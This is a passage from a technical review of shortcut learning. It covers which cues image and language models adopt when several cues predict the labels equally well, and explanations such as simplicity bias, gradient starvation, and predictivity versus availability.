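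On UTKFace, the networks classified the diagonal faces with about 100% accuracy, but none of the unbiased accuracies for the three listed cues was high enough to explain this. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used an unlabeled cue. They may be right, but a mixture of the listed cues could produce the same pattern. For example, a network that took a majority vote of age, gender and ethnicity would classify every diagonal face correctly. Each cue agrees with the majority in six of the eight combinations, so the network's unbiased accuracy would be only 75% for each. The low accuracies alone therefore don't establish that there was a fourth cue, and if there was one, the test could not identify it.

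### Why simple cues might win

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by considering all the possible settings of a network's weights. Many settings classify the diagonal images perfectly. Some of these produce a network that follows colour and others produce one that follows shape, but no setting can do both. The researchers argue that far more of these settings produce networks that follow simple cues than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a network that follows a simple cue.

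Training on the diagonal almost never produces networks that follow the unpopular cues, so to test this, the researchers trained networks on all combinations with labels for one cue, such as orientation. For a fair comparison, they did the same for colour. All of these networks classify the diagonal images correctly. The researchers then used the ResNet to compare the regions of weight space around these networks in three ways.

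They first changed the weights in random directions and measured the loss, which is how badly the network fits the diagonal images. The loss stayed low over a wide area around the colour network, which researchers call a flat minimum, and rose steeply around the orientation network. The difference was smaller for faces, where the loss was slightly flatter around the ethnicity network than around the age network. A numerical estimate of the curvature is less consistent with the cues that networks learn. The loss was steeper around the gender network than around the age network, although networks trained on the diagonal images rely on gender more than age.

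Next they moved a network's weights by a random amount and retrained it on the diagonal for 50 passes through the data. They recorded how far they could move the weights before the retrained network stopped following its original cue. A colour network went back to colour even after a large move, while the others gradually turned into colour networks. The order by this measure was colour, shape, scale, orientation, with shape and scale the wrong way round. The order for faces was correct (ethnicity, gender, age), but the retrained networks no longer clearly followed any one cue.

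Finally, they looked for a curve between two networks that used different cues, along which every intermediate network still fits the diagonal images. Between colour and orientation, the networks followed colour most of the way and switched near the orientation end. Between ethnicity and gender, the ethnicity part was longer. These results are suggestive, but length is a very rough guide to volume in a space with so many dimensions.

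The researchers then needed a measure of how simple a cue is that did not depend on which cue networks prefer. They started from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. For a cue, they define it as the complexity of the simplest classifier that fits the cue's labels,

$$K(p_{Y|X}) = \min_{f:\ \mathcal{L}(f;X,Y) < \delta} K(f),$$

where $p_{Y|X}$ is the rule that assigns labels to images, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\delta$ is a small threshold. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. As a substitute, the researchers made the ResNet narrower or wider and counted the weights in the smallest version that could learn a cue with less than 1% error on the training set.

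| Cue in DSprites | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

None of the networks tested could fully learn orientation. The order exactly matches the ResNet's order of preference for the cues. Four cues can be ordered in 24 ways, so a chance match is unlikely but possible.

The last step connects simplicity to volume. Earlier theoretical work by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that if you choose a network's weights at random, the probability $p(f)$ of getting a particular function $f$ roughly satisfies

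$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b},$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of the function's complexity and $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the upper limit by the same factor, so complex functions must be rare. But the formula is only an upper limit, which means that a particular simple function could be rare too. It also describes random weights, whereas a trained network arrives at its weights through many small adjustments. The retraining experiment partly fills this gap, because there the networks do go through training.

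I find the account reasonably convincing for DSprites and much less so for faces. Scimeca and colleagues did not estimate the complexity of ethnicity, gender or age, so the claim that ethnicity is the simplest of the three rests on the preference it is supposed to explain. Because they measured complexity with ResNets, their estimates partly reflect what is easy for a ResNet, which is closer to what later work calls availability than to the length of a program. Networks of quite different designs also preferred colour, which gives the account some support.

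### How far the order holds

In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues summarise the DSprites result as an order of preference among cues that holds regardless of architecture and training algorithm. This claim goes further than the evidence, which covers three architectures and one way of drawing each cue.

Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) used more cues in a slightly earlier study, *DiagViB-6*. They made images of handwritten digits that vary in position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture. They took three values of each property and matched two properties at a time, while the other four varied freely. They then tested the networks on pairings absent from training. A ResNet-18 trained on matched shapes and hues got essentially none of these right when scored by shape, because it followed hue. When shape was matched with texture, it followed shape. Both results agree with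 the order in Trifeature. Position beat every other cue, and texture lost to every other cue.

Texture was also hard to recognise in these images. The ResNet-18 classified it with only 62% accuracy even when no other cue was correlated with the label, compared with at least 99% for each of the other properties. Eulig and colleagues call their ranking dataset-dependent and note that they chose the values for each property arbitrarily. Earlier training also affected which cue the network used. A ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, with only its last layer trained on the new task, used position less often and followed hue when the two were matched. ImageNet labels carry little information about where an object is, so the network may have learned to ignore position.

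Counterexamples also easily overcame the preference for hue. When 5% of the training images broke the match between hue and shape, the ResNet-18's accuracy, scored by shape, rose from 0% to 98% on the previously missing pairings. These pairings now appeared in training, but they were still rare, and a network that kept following hue would have got them wrong.

More recent results reverse part of the order. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer learned to classify four shapes that mostly came with matching textures. On images where the two cues conflicted, the convolutional network followed texture 88% of the time and shape 6% of the time, and the transformer followed texture 94% of the time and shape 4%. When the convolutional network first trained on images with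 random textures, it followed shape in 81% of conflicts. Shape beat texture in Trifeature and in the digit images but lost here, so ranking the two cues makes little sense without saying how the images show them.

Networks don't always favour colour, either. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, networks kept the most accuracy with only shape left, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour. This is consistent with the DSprites results, because colour in that dataset was by construction as good a predictor as shape. In ordinary photographs, colour alone rarely identifies the object, so a network trained on them has much less to gain from using it.

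### The same test on people

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) trained people and a ResNet-50 on the same kind of ambiguous images. The images showed figures made of coloured patches, in five categories, and either of two cues alone predicted the category perfectly. One cue was always the figure's overall shape. The other was the position of one coloured patch, the colour of one segment, the average patch size, or the colour of the whole figure. The researchers tested each cue alone and in conflict with the other.

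With each of the first three alternatives, the 25 participants followed shape. They classified figures without the usual shape at 20% to 24% accuracy, no better than guessing, so they had learned nothing usable about the other cue. The ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, followed the other cue when the two conflicted, although it could often classify by shape alone at better than chance.

The researchers then made shape less reliable by including it in only 80% of the training images, while the other cue appeared in all of them. People still relied on shape, but the network now relied almost entirely on the other cue. This happened even when the researchers started with a ResNet-50 trained on repainted ImageNet photographs to favor shape and retrained only its last layer.

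The colour of the whole figure was the exception for people. When it was as predictive as shape, 12 participants mainly used shape and 13 mainly used colour. Their average results made it look as if they used both cues, but individually they mostly used one, like many of Trabasso and Bower's participants. The colour was not hard to learn, since people in a separate experiment with no consistent shapes classified the figures by colour with almost 99% accuracy.

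## Which rule language models take from ambiguous sentences

Sentences can be ambiguous in the same way as coloured shapes. English speakers turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question by moving "does" to the front. This example fits both a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and a grammatical structure rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules produce different questions from "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", because the first auxiliary, "don't", belongs to a clause inside the subject. The structure rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the word-order rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

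The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear the sentences that would distinguish the two rules, yet all children learn the structure rule, so people must have an inborn preference for rules of that kind. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, looked for such a preference in neural networks that had no earlier training. They generated sentences from a 75-word vocabulary and trained each network to repeat some of them and turn others into questions. The networks repeated sentences that could distinguish the rules during training, but didn't have to turn any into questions until the test. They scored only the first word of each answer because most networks garbled the rest.

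Eight of the designs that read a sentence word by word learned the training task. Two usually followed the structure rule (in 78% and 64% of test sentences), one followed each rule about equally often, and five mostly followed word order. The designs differed only in technical details with no obvious connection to grammar. Copies of a single design that differed only in their random seed followed the structure rule in anywhere from 17% to 90% of test sentences.

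A second task showed that none of these networks had a general preference for structure. They had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense after training on sentences where the verb could agree either with its subject or with the nearest noun. All of them almost always chose the nearest noun ("swim"). Only a network built around each sentence's correct grammatical tree followed structure in both tasks, in 99% and 94% of cases. The same design with incorrect trees did so in 5% and 7%. The network with correct trees could also learn the word-order rule when the training examples required it, so the trees gave it a preference without limiting what it could learn.

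Training on real speech, at least in modest amounts, did not produce the preference either. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report that two networks trained on about ten million words of conversation with children favored the structure rule for questions in only 26% and 15% of cases. Warstadt and colleagues studied the effect of training on much more text.

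### Twenty ambiguous tasks

Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models to sort sentences into two classes. They used Wilson's method of withholding the examples that would decide between two cues, so the training labels in each task fit both a linguistic cue and a surface cue. A simple program could check a surface cue from the words and letters alone, while checking a linguistic cue requires some knowledge of grammar.

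The four linguistic cues are whether the main verb ends in "-ing", whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb such as "slept", whether it contains an adjective, and whether it has the construction in "Sue is eager to sleep" instead of the one in "Sue is likely to sleep". (The two look alike, but "eager" describes Sue and "likely" describes the possibility that she will sleep.) The five surface cues are whether the sentence contains "the", whether it starts with "the", whether "the" comes before "a", whether the sentence is longer than a certain length, and whether it is in title case. Pairing each linguistic cue with each surface cue gives 20 tasks, and the researchers generated 50,000 sentences for each.

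These four sentences come from the task that pairs the main verb with the word "the":

| Sentence | Used for | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Training | 1 | 1 |
| These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | Training | 0 | 0 |
| These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Test | 1 | 0 |
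| These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | Test | 0 | 1 |

Each of these sentences contains a verb ending in "-ing", so a classifier can't find the linguistic cue by searching for that ending. It has to identify the main verb, which is "were impressing" in the third sentence and "had impressed" in the fourth. A classifier that does this labels the test pair 1 and 0, while one that looks for "the" labels it 0 and 1.

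The test sentences come from different templates because a classifier can otherwise succeed by memorising details of the training sentences. But in a new template, an unrelated rule can give the same labels as one of the listed cues. For example, a classifier may have learned from the training pair to check whether the *first* verb ends in "-ing". It labels the test pair 0 and 1, as a classifier that looks for "the" would, although it ignores that word. Warstadt and colleagues also made sentences in the new templates on which the two listed cues agree, such as "These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children". Both listed rules label this sentence 1, but the first-verb rule labels it 0, so these sentences can reveal that a classifier learned something else. Most tasks also use several training templates, which leaves fewer accidental rules that fit.

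The researchers summarise the answers to the test sentences in a linguistic bias score. This is the Matthews correlation between the classifier's answers and the labels according to the linguistic cue,

$$\text{score} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Here $TP$ and $TN$ count the sentences that the classifier correctly labels 1 and 0, and $FP$ and $FN$ count those it incorrectly labels 1 and 0. The cues always disagree in the test, so an answer that is wrong by the linguistic cue is right by the surface cue. The score is therefore 1 for a classifier that always follows the linguistic cue and −1 for one that always follows the surface cue. If there are 1,000 test sentences with each label and the classifier gets 800 of each right, the score is

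$$\frac{800 \cdot 800 - 200 \cdot 200}{1000 \cdot 1000} = 0.6.$$

A classifier that gives every sentence the same label makes the denominator zero, and by convention its score is 0.

A model can prefer one cue to another only if it can use both. Warstadt and colleagues therefore added nine control tasks, one for each cue, in which the labels depend only on that cue. If a model scored below 0.7 on a control task, they discarded its results for every ambiguous task with that cue. They had already dropped some candidate cues, such as whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, because most of their models could not learn them.

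### Learning a cue long before preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by predicting missing words. They trained 12 of them from scratch on text from Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public RoBERTa-base, which had learned from roughly 30 billion words. They fine-tuned the models 3,471 times across all the tasks and settings.

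Most models did almost perfectly on most of the control tasks. The exceptions were the adjective cue and the "eager" construction, which models trained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. But when the labels were ambiguous, all 12 new models showed a clear overall preference for surface cues. Only RoBERTa-base favored linguistic cues with any regularity, and it still followed the surface cue much of the time. A model can therefore need at least a hundred times as much text to prefer a linguistic cue as to learn one.

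Warstadt and colleagues estimated the figure of 30 billion words from the size of the training files (160 gigabytes), and they tested no model between 1 billion and 30 billion words. RoBERTa-base is also a single model, trained by another team on a wider mix of text that included news and web pages. The smaller models show the same trend, so the results are good evidence that the preference grew with pretraining, but they do not establish how much of the change between 1 billion and 30 billion words came from the amount of text.

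The preference also depended on the surface cue. Most models followed the linguistic cue over sentence length, even those with little pretraining. They strongly preferred title case to linguistic cues, and more weakly preferred the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a". Only RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic cue over the presence of "the", although "the" predicted every training label.

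### Counting the counterexamples it takes

Two models can both follow the surface cue every time but differ in how strongly they are biased toward it. To measure this, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples. One counterexample would be the first sentence of the table above with "the vase" changed to "some vase" and the label kept at 1. The fewer counterexamples a model needs before it switches to the linguistic cue, the weaker its bias toward the surface cue.

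| Words in pretraining | Counterexamples at which the linguistic cue starts to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | No full switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Switch already under way at 0% |

A training set had about 10,000 sentences, so 0.1% is only ten of them, and a classifier that follows only the surface cue still labels 99.9% of the training sentences correctly. In the task that paired irregular verbs with title case, ten counterexamples were enough for RoBERTa-base to adopt the verb cue, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred. Counterexamples can also make a classifier abandon a surface cue without making it adopt the intended one. In the same task, the models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped following title case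 but never began to follow the verb cue.

The scale has only four steps, including zero, and cannot separate the models trained on 10 million words from those trained on 100 million. It does separate the 100-million-word models from the billion-word ones, which the fully ambiguous tasks had shown only to prefer surface cues.

### Predicting the choice from how easily a model learns each cue

The control tasks show that a model can learn a cue, but not how quickly. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that the relative speed at which a model learns two competing cues predicts which one it will use after fine-tuning.

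They measured it by how briefly one could transmit a set of labels to someone who already has the sentences. The sender transmits the first block of labels at one bit each, then trains a classifier on that block and uses its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the classifier gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a coin toss costs one bit. The sender then retrains on everything sent so far and continues. For $m$ blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$, the total is

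$$L = |B_1| + \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in B_{i+1}} -\log_2 p_i(y \mid x),$$

where $p_i$ is the classifier trained on the first $i$ blocks. If the model learns a cue from few examples, $L$ is small. Lovering and colleagues divided $L$ for the shortcut by $L$ for the intended cue, so a ratio above 1 means that the intended cue is easier. They trained the whole network at each step, so this is a measure of availability, whereas a linear probe measures decodability.

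The first experiments trained a small network, without pretraining, on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the number 2 appeared. In the easiest version, the intended cue was whether the number 1 appeared, which took about 0.3 kilobits, slightly less than the shortcut. In the hardest version, the intended cue was whether the first number equalled the last, which took almost 400 kilobits. The counterexamples were sequences that contained a 2 but lacked the intended cue. The network made no errors in the easiest version once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training set, but in the hardest version it kept making errors even when they made up a large part of it.

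The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained models, including BERT and T5, to separate grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences. They made 20 datasets, each pairing a grammatical rule with a shortcut. In one, the intended rule was that the verb must agree with its subject, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" follows the rule and contains the shortcut. With "wounds" instead, the sentence is a counterexample, because it contains only the shortcut. For each dataset, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed to classify sentences almost perfectly.

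The models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended cue was easier relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation between this relative ease, expressed as a ratio, and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the intended cue was easier than the shortcut, the models tended to use it even without counterexamples.

The correlation is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the researchers often measured the ease of the intended cue with a task very close to the one whose outcome they wanted to predict. Sentences with the intended cue but no shortcut were often hard to construct, so they instead trained the model to separate sentences with both cues from counterexamples. On the number sequences, this method gave similar results to the more independent one. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not shown that ease of learning causes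 the model's choice, since they did not vary ease and observe the effect.

Even so, the result may explain how the models of Warstadt and colleagues could pass the control tasks for both cues and still prefer one. A model trained on thousands of unambiguous sentences may score almost perfectly on both tasks even if it needs far more examples to learn the linguistic cue than the other one. More pretraining might narrow that difference, but neither study tested this.

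### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in their prompt, with no change to their weights. Because a prompt has room for only a few examples, they are often ambiguous. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 examples whose labels, 0 and 1, fit two cues equally well. For instance, every positive review was about a film and every negative review was about a restaurant. They then tested the models on 1,200 texts for which the cues disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and repeated this with three random sets of examples.

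One version was the original GPT-3, and the other, text-davinci-002, had further training in following instructions. Both used sentiment much more often than almost every alternative, including topic, length, capital letters and the final punctuation mark. Neither used one rule clearly more often when the choice was between whether a comment was toxic and which group of people it mentioned.

The versions differed on harder tasks. In one of these tasks, the usual label is whether the first sentence implies the second. The table shows the share of answers that followed the alternative cue instead.

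| Alternative cue | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Government text or telephone call | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Words shared by the two sentences | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of the second sentence | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Si and colleagues conclude that the original model tends to prefer shallow cues. It did in the first three rows, but its answers were about even for length and leaned the other way for negation. It may also have been poor at judging implication from 16 examples, in which case following the source of the text would reflect its ability as much as its preference. The instruction-trained version always leaned towards the usual label. Its instruction training may have included similar tasks, but the two versions also had different pretraining data, so comparing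 them cannot isolate the effect of instruction training.

The researchers then tried to steer the models towards a chosen cue. They used meaningful label words instead of 0 and 1, added an instruction, added an explanation to each example, or replaced half of the examples with counterexamples. Without steering, the instruction-trained version followed the alternative cue in 30.5% of its answers, on average across all tasks. Explanations raised this to 64.3%, and label words and instructions each raised it to about 55%. Counterexamples raised it to only 51.6%, so the model followed the two cues about equally often even when half of the examples contradicted the cue it preferred.

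This looks very different from the results for the fine-tuned RoBERTa models, most of which changed cues when 1% of their training sentences were counterexamples. However, 1% of a fine-tuning set was about a hundred sentences, and here there were only eight. Si and colleagues suggest that a prompt works partly by helping the model identify a task it has already learned, which would explain why naming the cue can work better than adding evidence for it. The instruction-trained version followed the source of the text 95.5% of the time when the labels were "government" and "fiction", or similar words. Label words did not help when the chosen cue was how many words the two sentences shared.

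### The tasks in the BabyLM contest

Some of the 20 tasks later became part of a contest for language models trained on about as much language as a child encounters. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues describe the first round, held in 2023, which received 162 models trained on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers announced the ambiguous tasks only two weeks before the results were due, to keep teams from designing their models around the other tests.

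The best model under the standard rules, ELC-BERT, scored 0.47 after training on 100 million words and 0.29 after 10 million. On the linguistic bias scale, 0.47 would be a substantial preference for linguistic cues. But Bazin and colleagues give 0.10 and −0.01 for the same model, which is almost no preference. The likely reason is that the contest averaged two kinds of task. According to *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023), a report on one of the entries, the contest used five control tasks and six ambiguous ones and combined their scores. On a control task, a high score only means that the model learned the cue. If ELC-BERT averaged 0.91 on the control tasks and 0.10 on the ambiguous ones, the combined score is

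$$\frac{5 \times 0.91 + 6 \times 0.10}{11} \approx 0.47.$$

A control score of this size is plausible. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) report in *Mini Minds* that the models they examined scored above 0.9 on every control task except the one for the "eager" construction.

The same arithmetic changes the meaning of the organisers' result for Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights that had trained on about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They fine-tuned it on the tasks for comparison, and it scored 0.26. If that average also includes the control tasks, and Llama 2 did perfectly on them, its average on the ambiguous tasks was

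$$\frac{11 \times 0.26 - 5}{6} \approx -0.36.$$

Llama 2 could have had a positive score on the other tasks only if it averaged below 0.57 on the control tasks. It therefore probably leaned towards surface cues, even though it was trained on far more text than RoBERTa-base.

RoBERTa-base scored 0.24 in the contest, which by this reasoning also implies a preference for surface cues. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that it usually ignored "the". The contest kept only two of the surface cues, the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a", according to *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024). The contest's organisers also removed sentences with rare words and used their own fine-tuning program. A preference that reverses under such changes depends on the whole procedure as much as on the pretrained model.

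ELC-BERT's small positive score also casts some doubt on the idea that a model needs billions of words. It learned from only 100 million words but went through them more than 450 times, processing about 45 billion in total. Repetition may partly replace new text, or the model's design may have helped.

Bazin and colleagues report that most entries in the first round scored below zero and that later rounds dropped the tasks. They argue that these results undercut the claim that language models have refuted Chomsky, since models trained on about as much text as a child encounters still tend to choose the surface rule. They add that the failures don't prove Chomsky right, because they show only what current models do.

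## Why one cue beats another

Scimeca and colleagues explained a network's preference between equally predictive cues by how many weight settings produce the rule based on each cue. Other researchers have tried to predict which cue a network will use by following training step by step or by varying one property of a cue at a time.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that cue alone. If the cue is a single number, each piece is a cut on the number line. When one class has positive values and the other negative, one cut separates them. When the classes alternate in five bands, separating them takes four cuts.

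The researchers built inputs from 50 such numbers. Each number predicted the label perfectly, but one needed only a single cut, while the other 49 had five bands each. To measure how much the networks relied on a cue, the researchers shuffled its values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 banded cues at once changed neither the networks' answers nor their confidence. When the researchers removed the simple cue from the training data, the same networks learned the banded cues and reached 100% accuracy.

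These networks ignored the other cues altogether, which is a stronger effect than favoring one cue when cues conflict. The classifier $s = 3a + b$ from the discussion of image texture always follows $a$ when the cues conflict, but it becomes less confident when $b$ disagrees. The same happened with images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

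The simplest case shows why. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the simple cue $x_1$ equal $y$. Let the banded cue $x_2$ be 0 for one class, and $-1$ or $+1$ equally often for the other. Early in training, each example pushes the weight on a cue roughly in proportion to $y$ times the cue's value. For the simple cue this is

$$y\,x_1 = 1$$

on every example, so the pushes add up. For the banded cue it is 0 in one class and $+1$ or $-1$ equally often in the other, so the pushes cancel. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes the same contrast as steady gradients for the simple cue and fluctuating ones for the complex cue. Shah and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the simple cue quickly become larger than those on the banded cue by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, most of them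 noise. The proof covers only the first few steps of training, though by then the network already makes almost no errors.

The bias can also lower ordinary accuracy. In another experiment, the simple cue predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the other cues, which had seven bands, predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored 98% to nearly 100% on the training set, so they had memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a better cue.

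Straight pieces are hard to count for a cue like texture in a photograph. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several rival definitions of a simple cue. For example, it could be a cue that a smaller network can learn, one that varies slowly across inputs, or one that a linear probe can decode before training. Paren expects these definitions to agree in most practical cases, but "simple" still has no single meaning.

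### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias explains why a network learns one cue first, but not why it fails to learn the other later. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) proposed an answer called gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a general account.

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for an example whose correct label gets probability $p$. With two classes, the example pushes the log-odds of the correct label up with strength

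$$1 - p.$$

At the start of training, the network gives the correct label a probability $p$ of about 0.5. Each example changes the weights in proportion to its remaining error, $1 - p$, which is also about 0.5. The network learns the easier cue faster, and once this cue alone brings $p$ to 0.99, the error has fallen to 0.01. The same error scales the training signal for the harder cue, so that signal is now a fiftieth of its original size. The harder cue still predicts the label perfectly, but the network has almost no error left to correct by learning it.

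The formula also suggests why a few counterexamples can have so much effect. Suppose ten of 10,000 training examples are counterexamples, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 on the ordinary examples and almost 0 on the counterexamples. The ordinary examples push with a total strength of $9{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 10$. Each counterexample pushes with a strength of almost 1, so the ten together also total about 10.

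For the formal result, Pezeshki and colleagues treat a very wide network, whose output is almost a linear function of its weights. They split what the network can learn into separate directions. Each direction $j$ has a strength $s_j$, and the trained network responds to it by an amount $z_j^*$. They show that if the same examples involve two directions, and the first is stronger, then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0.$$

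Making the strong direction stronger therefore reduces the network's final response to the weak one, even though the weak one has not changed. The proof assumes two classes, two directions and only a slight overlap between them.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the square of the network's output. This discourages extreme confidence, so $p$ stays further from 1 and the examples keep changing the network's weights. They tested it on Colored MNIST, in which the network must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 and each digit is red or green. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The network with the penalty had still learned colour but was less confident in it, so shape could outweigh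 it.

The test has two weaknesses. First, the researchers tuned the penalty using the test images. Second, 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so digit shape could predict a training label at most 75% of the time, less often than colour did. A network that relied on colour was using the more predictive cue, so we can't tell from the result how much it relied on colour because colour was easy to learn. The formal measure of strength has the same problem, since a direction can be strong because it is predictive or because it is easy to learn.

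### Separating predictivity from availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data in which they could change either property without changing the other.

Each example starts as two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the intended cue, which the paper calls the core feature. The researchers draw each number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The best guess from one number alone is its sign, which is right with probability

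$$\rho = \Phi(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(\mu)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $\mu$. A predictivity of 0.90 needs a mean of 1.28, and 0.85 needs 1.04.

The classifier never sees these two numbers. It receives 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factor $\alpha$ is the cue's amplification. Doubling $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut vary twice as much in the input but adds no information about the label. Hermann and colleagues also varied what they call nesting, by passing a cue through several layers of a random nonlinear network, which the classifier then has to undo.

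They tested each trained network on a 30 × 30 grid of values of $z_s$ and $z_c$. With the answers $\hat{y}_i$ written as $+1$ and $-1$, its reliance on the shortcut over $n$ test points is

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right).$$

This is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, $-1$ for one that uses only the core cue, and 0 for one that uses both equally. An ideal classifier would also make some use of the shortcut, so the researchers subtract its score:

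$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

The optimal classifier here is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell curve to each class and picks the class whose curve makes the input more probable.

In the main experiments, the core cue had a predictivity of 0.90, and the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal weights are in the ratio

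$$\frac{\mu_c - 0.6\,\mu_s}{\mu_s - 0.6\,\mu_c} = \frac{1.28 - 0.62}{1.04 - 0.77} \approx 2.5$$

in favor of the core cue, which gives the optimal classifier a reliance of about $-0.67$.

When the cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with greater amplification. Hermann and colleagues report that, with enough amplification, a network can prefer the shortcut even though it predicts less well. A positive shortcut bias is not enough to show this, because at predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90 the bias has to exceed 0.67 before the shortcut has more influence than the core cue. The paper gives a bias of 0.53 for one network, which would leave the core cue with slightly more influence. Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 95% cue shows more clearly that a network can rely on the less predictive cue over the more predictive one.

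Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks had a larger bias, using a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core cue. Networks with nonlinear activation functions, which let a network represent more than straight-line relationships, also had a larger bias than linear networks on the same data. Linear networks with one hidden layer were nearly unbiased, but adding a nonlinearity to that layer produced a clear bias. As expected, networks also favored a less nested cue, which took fewer layers to undo.

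### Object size, backgrounds and smiles

Hermann and colleagues then turned the two hidden numbers into pictures. The shortcut set the colour of a circle and the core cue set the colour of a square, and both shapes appeared at random positions. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even though the colour predicted the label no better. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's. Large backgrounds may have an advantage over small foreground objects for the same reason.

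The Waterbirds photographs show landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The researchers kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how often the background matched. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell steeply, and much more than it would for an optimal classifier. A similar pattern appeared in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. There, the network had to predict whether annotators had labeled a face attractive, and the other cue was whether the person was smiling.

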